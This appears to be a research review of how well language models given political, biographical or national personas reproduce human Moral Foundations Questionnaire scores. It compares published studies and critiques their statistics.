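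The conservative prompt also moved the model's scores in the right direction. It increased the distance from anonymous liberals from 4.03 to 6.03, and in every sample the resulting profile was closer to conservatives than to moderates or liberals. The liberal persona worked less well, producing a profile closer to moderates than to liberals in both the anonymous and the American samples.

The conservative persona went wrong most clearly on fairness. Human conservatives rate fairness highly, but GPT-3 lowered its score when told to be conservative. This result may not apply to other models, even those from the same period. Abdulhai and colleagues found that PaLM and other versions of GPT-3 did not adapt to political prompts as the DaVinci2 version did.

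### Twelve open-weight models

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta, Mistral, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba released them in 2023 or 2024. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times with no persona and 50 times with each of three personas, described as "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative, for a total of 2,400 completed questionnaires across all twelve models.

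Münker first measured how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly under the same persona. The average variance, available for only seven of the twelve models, was 0.150 without a persona, 0.184 for liberals, 0.237 for conservatives and 0.372 for moderates. These variances correspond to typical deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6 rating points.

Answers varied most with the moderate persona, which Münker suggests is because "moderate" is an ambiguous word. But much of the difference comes from one model, Qwen 72B, whose answers had a variance of 1.122 with that persona. Without Qwen 72B, the average variance for the moderate persona falls to 0.25, slightly below the conservative average. Personas did not always make answers less consistent. Llama 3 70B's answers varied less with the conservative persona than with no persona.

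The comparison with people covers all twelve models and uses the same three human samples as the GPT-3 study. This table averages each persona's distance from the matching group over the three samples:

| Model | Liberal persona to liberals | Conservative persona to conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 1.37 |
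| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.87 | 1.36 |

The averages are 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives. Nine models match liberals better, while Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B match conservatives better. A persona can be consistent without being accurate. Llama 3 70B gave some of the steadiest answers as a conservative but had the worst match of all.

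Münker describes these distances as mean squared errors in the text but as absolute differences in the caption of the results table. The numbers fit the caption. In five of the models, the conservative persona is closer to the anonymous conservatives than to the anonymous liberals by exactly 0.254, even though its distance from the liberals ranges from 1.008 to 1.615. If these were squared errors, the gap would grow with the distance. The averages are therefore in rating points per foundation. Multiplied by five to cover all five foundations, the conservative figure is 4.9, well above the 2.4 to 3.0 that GPT-3 scored as a conservative.

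The constant gap implies that each of these five models' conservative personas scored outside the range of the three human groups on every foundation. The gap was only 0.254, which suggests that the personas scored too high on every foundation, including care and fairness. A caricature of a conservative would instead score too low on care and fairness and too high on the other three. It would be closer to conservatives than to liberals by at least 0.72 points per foundation, because GPT-3's conservative persona had a gap that large with the same human sample.

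The prompt may have contributed. Münker's published example lists six labels, from 0 to 5, but limits the model's response to a number from 1 to 5. A model that followed this limit could not give the lowest rating, which would raise scores under any persona.

Münker interprets the poorer match with conservatives as a left-leaning bias. The distances alone don't establish this, since the conservative personas could instead be too extreme.

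### Predicting a party's answers

A model might know how conservatives answer the MFQ and still fail to answer like a conservative when told to be one. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge without role-play by asking six models to predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer the MFQ. They compared the predictions with the answers of 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats.

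They measured exaggeration with a number γ (gamma), defined by:

predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

If Republicans really average 4.0 and Democrats 3.0, a γ of 0 means the model correctly predicts 4.0 for Republicans, and a γ of 0.6 means it predicts 4.6. A negative γ means the model underestimates the difference or gets its direction wrong. Jeoung and colleagues reversed the scales for care and fairness so that a higher number always meant a more typically Republican answer.

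On average, γ was 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.45 for Gemini Pro, 0.27 for GPT-3.5, 0.02 for Llama 2 70B and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B. The values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.13 for GPT-4. Most of the models therefore got the direction of the difference right but not its size. Llama 2 70B hardly exaggerated on average, which fits its good match with conservatives in Münker's study.

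The models exaggerated Republicans' loyalty and authority scores most, and distorted their care and purity scores very little. They also exaggerated Democrats' scores in the opposite direction, which makes it less likely that models misrepresent only conservatives.

### What newer models show

Later models still shift in the expected direction. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B and had them judge moral dilemmas. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. Political ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects of the persona attributes.

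No one appears to have repeated the comparison of political personas' MFQ scores with people's on models released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence is from an opinion polling study, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which gave Republican and Democratic personas briefing material and asked for their attitudes to each party. GPT-5.1 personas' attitudes to the opposing party went the opposite way from people's, and their attitudes to their own party overshot people's. Gemini personas' attitudes were close to people's on the opposing party but went the wrong way on their own. Newer models can evidently still misrepresent partisans, though this study measured attitudes to parties rather than moral foundations scores.

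### Caricature in the training text

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 absorbed a caricature of conservatism from its training data. Much of the writing about conservatives comes from their opponents, so a model trained on it could learn the opponents' view.

People do have such a caricature. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 2,212 Americans to fill in the MFQ as themselves, as a "typical liberal" or as a "typical conservative". Each person completed some of these versions. The table averages the relevance and agreement halves of the questionnaire:

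| Foundation | Guess: typical liberal | Actual liberals | Guess: typical conservative | Actual conservatives | Extreme conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.75 | 3.77 | 2.59 | 3.21 | 3.08 |
| Fairness | 3.83 | 3.77 | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.01 |
| Loyalty | 2.17 | 2.23 | 3.04 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| Authority | 2.21 | 2.42 | 3.75 | 3.23 | 3.49 |
| Purity | 1.84 | 1.98 | 3.56 | 3.03 | 3.21 |

The average guess about liberals was off by a total of about 0.5 points across the five foundations. For conservatives, the total was about 2.8 points, close to GPT-3's error when it played a conservative. The imagined conservative was more extreme on every foundation than even the people who called themselves strongly conservative.

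The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, which affects these averages. But all three groups underestimated how relevant conservatives consider care to be, liberals by 1.5 standard deviations, moderates by 0.8, and conservatives themselves by 0.4. A model trained on text from all three groups could therefore pick up the same error even if its developers chose the text without bias.

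But models do not simply copy this stereotype. Applying Jeoung and colleagues' formula to the table gives an average γ of about 1.0 for people's guesses about conservatives, higher than for any of the six models. The comparison is rough because it compares ideology with party membership and uses different samples. People also greatly underestimated conservatives' concern for care, while the models' predictions for Republicans were nearly right on care.

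In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked inside language models for the influence of political text. They ran eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, under two system prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the lists for words such as "bad" from the lists for their opposites to get a direction that runs from bad to good. They built 33 such directions, including soft to hard and collective to individual, and measured how closely each pair of directions lined up under each persona.

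In Llama 3.1 8B, words that leaned towards "liberal" also leaned towards "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words that leaned towards "conservative" also leaned towards "good" (0.79). Without a system prompt, the correlation was 0.02. The conservative persona also linked "hard" with "good" and "strong", and the liberal persona linked "collective" with both.

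Kozlowski and colleagues then trained much simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. For each of the 528 pairs of directions, they compared the difference between liberal and conservative text with the difference between the two personas. The correlation between these two sets of differences averaged 0.64 over the eight models. This is good evidence that a short political prompt makes a model draw on real differences in how the two sides use language.

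The correlation is weaker evidence about caricature, because it ignores the size of differences and would be the same if the personas exaggerated every one threefold. The comparison text also came from partisans themselves, not from people describing their opponents. But podcasters and campaign staff may be more extreme than the average voter, so a model could exaggerate conservatism by imitating conservatives who write a lot. Nothing in these results suggests that the models represent the liberal perspective better than the conservative one.

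### What post-training may add

Post-training could make a conservative persona less accurate by keeping the model close to its default values. This is what people usually mean by a left-leaning bias, and some recent results seem to support the idea. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on political traits in role-play. The models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones, and scored lowest on deference to authority, at 6.1.

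A model that carried this left-wing leaning into a conservative persona would score too low on authority. Studies of conservative personas and predictions mostly find exaggeration instead, so the leaning can't be the whole explanation, though it could explain part of the error. Post-training may keep care and fairness scores high whatever the persona, as Lee and colleagues suggested, while the label "conservative" raises scores on the other three foundations far above the human average. The persona would then score too high on every foundation, as five of Münker's models apparently did.

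This account also fits the difference from GPT-3. DaVinci2, which had less post-training than current assistants, scored lower on fairness when told it was conservative. DaVinci3, which OpenAI is thought to have trained further with human feedback, did not adapt to political prompts in the same way. In Münker's results, Llama 3 70B matches conservatives much less closely than Llama 2 70B does, and Gemma 2 27B less closely than Gemma 7B. But each new generation also had new pre-training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training.

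Jeoung and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B before and after post-training more directly. They asked both versions where the two parties stand on political issues, on scales of up to seven points. Post-training widened the predicted gap on women's rights from 1 point to 3 but narrowed it on health insurance from 6 to 4, so it did not exaggerate party differences on every issue. The test used policy questions, however, and we would learn more about moral foundations from the same comparison on the MFQ.

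Part of the exaggeration may be easy to remove. Jeoung and colleagues showed models their own answers, explained how stereotypes overstate whatever makes a group distinctive, and asked them to revise the answers. On the MFQ, this cut their index of stereotyping for GPT-4 from 157 to 18, compared with 23 for the real respondents' answers. Since GPT-4 could evidently give less stereotyped answers, its initial exaggeration was not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

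### Are the human scores a fair target?

The distances also depend on who was in the reference samples. The three samples that both Abdulhai and Münker used come from papers published between 2009 and 2012, and American politics has changed a good deal since then. A model trained mostly on later text might represent today's conservatives better than these distances suggest, but checking this would require new human data.

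The samples also consist of website visitors and students, and conservatives who volunteer for online psychology studies may be unusually moderate. Graham and colleagues had too many people in their data who were only slightly conservative, so they added the comparison with extreme conservatives. This reduced the total error in people's guesses by only about a fifth, from 2.8 to 2.2, so a moderate sample is unlikely to explain most of the error.

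The 2009 study asked the 1,613 people in the anonymous sample only how relevant various considerations were, whereas the models answered both halves of the questionnaire. In the 2012 data, using the relevance half alone instead of both halves changes the conservatives' profile by a total of about 0.8 points and the liberals' by about 1.0. The doubling of GPT-3's distance from anonymous conservatives is therefore less reliable than it looks. The distance also increased in the American and Korean samples, but by less (0.33 and 0.40).

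### What a one-word label leaves out

The ambiguity of the word "conservative" doesn't explain why the models match conservatives less well. The word could describe a devout churchgoer, a business owner who wants lower taxes or a libertarian who dislikes authority. If this ambiguity were the cause, the models' answers should vary more from run to run when they are given a conservative persona. Münker did find somewhat more variation for conservative personas than for liberal ones, but only because of one model, Mistral 7B. Without it, the average variation is slightly lower for conservative personas (0.17) than for liberal ones (0.18).

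A bare label may also lead the model to answer every item in the way that best signals conservatism. The prompt "You are politically conservative" describes only the person's politics, whereas real conservatives' jobs, families and friends also affect their answers. Graham and colleagues noted that people asked about a "typical" conservative may likewise imagine someone who follows the party line instead of an average member of the group.

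This would exaggerate liberals too, as it did in the party predictions, but the error may be smaller when a model plays a liberal. Liberal profiles are high in care and fairness, and most assistants already score highly on both, so the label has less to change. One way to test whether the bare label causes the exaggeration is to describe the person more fully, for instance with demographic details, as *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues) does. If the label is the cause, a model given more detail about someone should rely less on that person's politics.

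## What changes when the model is given a life story instead of a label?

In 2025, Smith-Vaniz and colleagues gave four chat models short biographies as well as political labels. For conservatives, the biographies made the models match real people less closely. But they chose almost every biographical detail because it goes with one political side, so the result may reflect the effect of adding political cues more than the effect of life stories in general.

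### Three prompts for the same statements

The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna 30B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions. They rated their agreement with statements from the second of the 2009 studies, such as that they would be outraged to see a mother slapping her child. The statements resemble the agreement half of the MFQ-30, and the test had no relevance half. The human reference sample was the 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives who took part in that study.

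In the default condition, the prompt contained only answering instructions. In the label condition, it also asked for answers "from the perspective of someone with" a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". In the biography condition, the model received one of 28 character sketches, 14 liberal and 14 conservative.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues built the sketches from Pew Research Center surveys. They looked for traits that are common among liberals or conservatives and whose holders also lean towards that same group. The liberal list includes living in a city, being under 50, having no religion and feeling good about the economy. The conservative list includes living in a rural area, being 45 to 65, being Protestant, having no degree and worrying about money. Each sketch combines four to nine of these traits.

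One liberal sketch describes Sarah Kim, a 35-year-old urban planner in Seattle. She is an atheist of Korean heritage who campaigns on the environment and organises neighbourhood art festivals. She has just won a big promotion and feels optimistic about the economy. One conservative sketch describes John Davidson, 61, who owns a hardware store in a small Iowa town and is losing customers to chain stores and online shops. He went to work straight after high school and holds Protestant values of hard work and duty to family.

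No sketch names the person's own party or ideology. But one of the paper's research questions describes the models as playing both a persona and a political ideology, so the prompts may also have included an ideological label.

### Further from conservatives, not closer

The table shows how far the models' average was above or below that of the matching human group, in rating points.

| Foundation | Liberals: default | Liberals: label | Liberals: biography | Conservatives: default | Conservatives: label | Conservatives: biography |
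|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.73 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.97 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.66 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | +1.30 | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.48 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.65 | +0.49 | +1.38 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 4.41 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 3.49 | 3.15 | 4.74 |

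The paper prints five of these gaps with the opposite sign, but the differences it reports between prompts are consistent only with the signs used here. On purity, for example, default answers were 0.65 above those of human conservatives, and the conservative label lowered them by 0.16. That leaves a gap of +0.49, where the paper prints −0.49.

The liberal label cut the total error by four fifths. The liberal biographies did slightly worse, mainly because they pushed the authority score too low. The conservative label hardly helped, and the conservative biographies left the models' scores further from those of real conservatives than they were with no persona.

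With conservative biographies, the model overshot human conservatives most on authority (effect size d = 2.644) and purity (2.300), and less on loyalty (0.893), care (0.465) and fairness (0.240). With liberal biographies, the largest gap was 0.542, on authority.

The conservative label significantly changed the models' default answers only on fairness, lowering the rating by 0.34 points (d = 0.318). The liberal label lowered authority and purity by about 1.6 points each. A habit of agreeing would produce much the same scores as conservative views, so these results don't show that the models are conservative by default. Agreement always raises a foundation's score in this test, real conservatives score fairly high on all five foundations, and the default answers were above both human groups on every foundation.

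That general agreeableness also makes it hard to see whether the biographies produced a caricature. One way to remove it is to subtract each condition's average gap from its five separate gaps. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for Americans' 2012 guesses about a "typical conservative".

| Foundation | Conservative label | Conservative biography | People's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
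| Care | +0.17 | −0.39 | −0.68 |
| Fairness | 0.00 | −0.66 | −0.72 |
| Loyalty | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.46 |
| Authority | −0.19 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Purity | −0.14 | +0.43 | +0.47 |

With the overall level of the scores removed, the label in this experiment gives a profile of roughly the right shape, so its error was mostly in the level. The biographies still give a profile close to the popular stereotype, with scores too low on care and fairness and too high on authority and purity.

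### How solid are the effect sizes?

The two largest effect sizes, for purity and authority, exaggerate the gap. Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of the ratings, and the spread here is unusually small. Authority's gap is only about a fifth larger than loyalty's (1.38 points against 1.13), yet its d is three times as large. Dividing each reported difference by its d gives a spread on purity and authority of 0.5 to 0.6 points in every comparison that involves the conservative biographies, and 0.8 to 1.1 in the corresponding comparisons that don't. With the spread from the comparison between people and default answers, d would be about 1.6 for purity and 1.7 for authority, which are still very large effects. The small spread also means that fourteen different conservative lives got nearly the same ratings on these two foundations.

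It is unclear which rating scale the models used. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 6 in both the preprint and the conference version, but the prompt they quote has labels from 0 to 5, and they don't mention converting one to the other. Those labels belong to a worked example inside the prompt, so the real items may have come with their own scale. If the models did answer from 0 to 5 and nobody converted the ratings, every model score is a point too low, and the true gap on authority for the conservative biographies is 2.4 points. But conservatives averaged 3.23 on authority in the 2012 data, which corresponds to 4.23 on a 1-to-6 scale, so the personas would have had to average about 6.6, above the maximum of 6. The items were not identical, but this still makes a missing conversion unlikely. A constant error would not affect the comparisons between prompts or the second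 table.

The significance tests are much weaker than they look because Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled the four models and treated every repeated answer as independent. If each model gave an item the same rating 50 times, the test would treat 200 answers as independent when there were only four, and its standard error would be about seven times too small. They acknowledge that some models, especially Vicuna, hardly varied, and they don't report how many runs they made. Pooling could also hide models that moved in opposite directions, which matters most for the finding that the conservative label changed little.

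The human data are from 2009, and the people in them are a poor match for the characters in the sketches. All fourteen liberal characters are secular and twelve of the fourteen conservatives are Protestant or Catholic, whereas real liberals and conservatives are more religiously mixed. Part of the overshoot could be accurate, because an older churchgoer in rural Mississippi may well care more about purity than the average conservative who volunteered for an online study. Most of it probably isn't, since even the strong conservatives in the 2012 data scored less than 0.3 points above other conservatives on authority and purity.

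The researchers were also not always consistent in labeling the personas' politics. They describe Maria Torres, a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico with mounting bills, as a liberal in the main text but a conservative in the appendix.

A description doesn't always have this effect. When Andersen and Dichas told models that they were an adult Norwegian survey respondent living in a welfare state, the profiles of the three models that passed their attention check moved 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. That persona was short and didn't suggest one political side.

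### Which traits change a judgment?

A biography mixes many traits, so researchers can't tell which ones the model used. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) varied six traits separately: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers drew 500 random combinations and gave them as personas to the four models in the table below. Each persona judged 131 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, on a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). The researchers had picked conflicts on which human judges split evenly, so the human average was 3.

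| Model | Average without a persona | Traits with a significant effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | Age, gender, country, ideology, personality |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.63 | Age, ideology, personality |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.61 | Age, ideology, personality |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.15 | Age, ideology, personality |

Social class had no significant effect in any model. Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more than younger ones. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the narrator least, and those on the authoritarian right most. In GPT-4o, male personas were harsher than female and non-binary ones, and Chinese personas harsher than French ones.

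The size of these effects is harder to judge, because the paper shows the group averages only as bars and reports no effect sizes. Statistical significance is a poor guide to size. With 500 personas and 131 conflicts, each model makes 65,500 judgments, and if the test counted each one separately, even a difference of about 0.03 points between two ideologies would be significant. Xiao and colleagues found that politics had almost no effect on judgments of similar conflicts.

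The paper does give figures for some other changes to the prompt, which provide a sense of scale. Adding a persona lowered GPT-4o's average from 2.86 to 2.72 and raised Llama 4's from 2.61 to 2.71. Reversing the order of the two possible verdicts moved GPT-4o by about as much (0.13 points) and Llama 4 by more than three times as much (0.34). Averages can hide personas that shift scores in different directions, but casting the model as someone in the quarrel evidently had a much larger effect than giving it a persona. GPT-4o averaged 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent.

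The researchers also scored the answers on six moral foundations, with liberty as the sixth. These scores describe the values in a model's answers to the conflicts, so they aren't comparable with MFQ ratings. Where gender had a significant effect, female personas put more weight on care and male personas put more on authority. Where country had a significant effect, Chinese personas stressed authority and purity. Agreeable personas scored highest on care, and conscientious ones stressed authority and loyalty.

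The researchers conclude from these results that subjective traits such as ideology and personality matter more than objective ones such as age or country. The prompts favoured that result, because age was a single number while personality came with a paragraph of description, and some of those paragraphs state moral or political views outright. The description of high openness includes "your views are liberal", and the one for low agreeableness begins "You are a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness". A fair comparison would describe objective traits at equal length, for example what it is like to be 60, and would leave statements of values out of every description.

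### Why models might flatten groups

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that the usual way of training models makes two errors likely when a model plays a particular kind of person.

They call the first error misportrayal, and it resembles what Abdulhai and colleagues suggested about conservatives. Text that mentions an identity such as blindness is often written by people who don't share it, so a model told to speak as a blind person will tend to imitate what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. The second error is flattening. They argue that training a model to predict likely text favours the typical answer over the range of answers that a group's members would give.

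The researchers tested this in 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Wizard-Vicuna. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers was closer to the models' answers.

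When models playing a White person were asked what life is like for them in America, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for personas with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary personas. On political questions, White personas no longer showed this pattern in most combinations, but personas with impaired vision still did. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned pictures of border crowds that it couldn't fully see. The effect disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

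Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 attempts, the two GPT models typically used only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. By 1.4, GPT-4 was producing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

The evidence for flattening is stronger than the explanation. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, doesn't reward a model for always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70% of the people in some situation write "yes" and 30% write "no". A model that predicts 70/30 gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that exaggerates the majority to 90/10 gets 0.76, so a perfect predictor would reproduce the group's variety. Post-training, which rewards particular kinds of answer, is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it for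 the GPT models. If so, their prediction that newer models will share the flaw depends on how companies do post-training as well as on the form of online text.

Newer models also seem to give less varied answers than people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents from Gemini and GPT-5-mini with real ones on ten questions. On every question, both models' answers were more concentrated on a single option than people's were. One question, which asks whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders, is close to the loyalty and authority foundations. On that question, 31% of people chose the most popular answer, compared with 52% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 43% of GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's respondents also agreed with the statement less than people did, by 0.81 standard deviations.

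Wang and colleagues didn't use any moral foundations items, but the two errors they describe match what the conservative biographies produced: a profile shaped like the popular stereotype, and too little variation between characters. They also object that prompting by identity treats a trait such as race as the explanation for a person's opinions. When they only wanted varied answers, random personas with pets and favourite meals worked at least as well as demographic ones in most of the models.

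### Interviews instead of sketches

Most of this criticism concerns personas that contain very little information. One response is to give the model much more information, taken from a real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the current version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, then predicted each person's answers from different kinds of information. The table shows how often its predictions exactly matched their answers.

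| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

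An earlier version of this research became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. On the same measure, demographic details alone scored about 70%. This measure makes weaker methods look better than they are. With the newer data, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5) without any knowledge of the individual.

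The self-written paragraph, the closest thing in the experiment to the sketches of Sarah Kim and John Davidson, did no better than that guess. A personal story of a few sentences apparently isn't enough to replace a stereotype, since the model's predictions from the paragraph were 15.6 percentage points closer to its predictions from age, gender, race, ideology and party alone than to the person's actual answers.

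The simulated people were less stereotyped when the model had more information about them. Their answers had 70% of the spread of real answers when the model was given only demographic details, and 87% when it was given interviews and surveys combined. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 in reality, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the combined ones, so the simulated liberals and conservatives in the combined version were still too predictable, but much less so than with demographics alone.

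The interviews helped because of their content, not their narrative form. Bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, nearly as good as full transcripts, and a random fifth of the transcript, about 1,300 words, gave 67.1%. Survey answers, which have no narrative, did as well as interviews.

The extra information did not help predict how people behaved in five economic games played for real money, in which they decide, for example, how much to share with a stranger. No version did better than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant. This is a reason for caution about morality in particular, since people's accounts of their values may not show how generous they are when it costs them money.

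### Has this worked for moral foundations?

Published results do not yet show how a life story changes a model's moral foundations scores. Park and colleagues measured social attitudes, personality, economic choices and responses to five experiments, but they did not give their participants the MFQ.

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*. They used OpenAI models to create personas of 25 real chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies, with four versions of each. The first version had demographic and career details. The second could search the executive's interviews, speeches and news coverage. The third had the same details as the first, plus five moral foundations scores that software had calculated from the words in those texts. The fourth had both the scores and the texts. Every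 version then filled in the MFQ.

When personas received the scores without the texts, their answers correlated with those scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for care, fairness, loyalty and purity, but only 0.18 for authority. Personas given only the texts or only the biographical details showed little consistent agreement with the scores. Adding the texts to the scores made the match worse, with correlations falling to 0.35 for fairness and 0.38 for loyalty.

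This is weak evidence against rich profiles, because the executives never took the MFQ themselves. The researchers compared the personas with a word-based estimate from the executives' public statements, many of which other people may have drafted. A persona that answered exactly as an executive would could therefore still have scored badly. The other personas' success is also less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt included the scores they were supposed to reproduce. Even then, the correlations mean that the supplied scores accounted for less than half of the variation in the answers.

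A low average error wouldn't show that a model has captured the individual either, because predicting scores near the population average also keeps the error low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and many of the predictions stayed near that average. A convincing test for moral foundations would involve interviewing people, having them take the MFQ twice, and checking whether a model's profile for each person is closer to that person's scores than to those of others with the same politics and background.

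Models given rich profiles would probably match real people's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) at least in part. The MFQ asks people to describe their own values, so it is more like an attitude survey or a personality test than a game with money at stake. On a personality test, using interviews and surveys together raised the correlation between simulated and real traits from 0.73 to 0.86.

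## Do a nationality and the language of the questions bring the scores closer to a country's people?

Telling a model that it is from China makes its moral foundations scores slightly more like those of Chinese people, and asking the questions in Chinese has about the same effect. But in the largest test of both methods, every model still answered more like an American. Results for other countries are more mixed, and some studies show only that assigning a nationality changes the scores, not that it makes them more accurate.

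### Twenty models and two countries

Haslett and colleagues tested twenty models, including the American models Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered the MFQ-2 in English and in Chinese, and in each language it answered with a Chinese persona, an American persona and no persona. The human reference samples were 517 Chinese and 515 American participants from the study that introduced the questionnaire.

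They standardised a model's 36 average ratings and each person's 36 ratings, then compared them using cosine similarity. For standardised ratings, cosine similarity equals correlation, so 0 means the two sets of ratings are unrelated.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The table gives the results for both questionnaires. A "matching" persona, language or company is one from the same country as the person in the comparison.

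| | MFQ-2 | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between a model and a person | 0.207 | 0.430 |
| Gain from a matching persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Gain from a matching language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Gain from a matching company | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Americans' lead over Chinese people, no persona | 0.175 | 0.278 |

When a model switches from the American persona to the Chinese one, its similarity to Chinese people rises by 0.014 on average and its similarity to Americans falls by 0.014, so the Americans' lead shrinks by 0.028. Switching the questions from English to Chinese reduces the lead by another 0.034. For a model that starts with the American persona and English questions, changing both would reduce the lead from roughly 0.21 to 0.14.

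All these gains are statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with more than 80,000 pairings of a person and a set of model answers. The persona and the language have independent effects, so combining them gives about the sum of the two.

On the MFQ-2, both the persona and the question language worked better when they matched the model's country of origin. The reported coefficients imply that a Chinese persona and Chinese questions together raise a Chinese model's similarity to Chinese people by about 0.046, and an American model's by only 0.017. But without a persona, the Chinese models' MFQ-2 answers were no more Chinese than the American models'. On the World Values Survey, personas worked slightly better when they were from the other country.

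The persona could have changed many of a model's ratings and still produced a gain of only 0.014, if the changes had little to do with how Chinese and American people differ. On the World Values Survey, a nationality also affected whether some models answered at all. Without a persona, five of the twenty models refused certain items in every run, including whether abortion is justifiable. When the models had a nationality, the researchers had to exclude only three.

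### Why the average Chinese profile looked American

On the MFQ-2, the average of all the Chinese ratings was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, it was closer to individual Chinese people, as one would expect.

This can happen when the members of one group agree with each other less than the members of the other do. For standardised ratings, the following holds for any profile:

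average similarity to a group's members = C × similarity to the group's average

C measures agreement within the group. It is 1 if all members give the same standardised ratings and close to 0 if their ratings are unrelated. Suppose C is 0.3 for the Chinese sample and 0.5 for the American one, and the two national averages have a similarity of 0.7. The Chinese average then scores 0.3 with Chinese individuals and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with Americans.

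These numbers are invented, but the actual result implies that C was lower in the Chinese sample. Haslett and colleagues take it as a sign of how much values vary within a society. C would also be lower if respondents answered carelessly or understood the items in different ways.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the size of the models' American lead. In the example, a model with a similarity of 0.6 to both national averages would score 0.18 with Chinese people and 0.30 with Americans, so it would look more American than Chinese even though it was equally close to both averages.

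Haslett and colleagues found in a follow-up analysis that the lead was much larger for each of the twenty models than for the Chinese average. This result is inconclusive, because the equally close model in the example also has a larger lead (0.12) than the Chinese average (0.05). Dividing each similarity by the group's C would make the comparison fairer.

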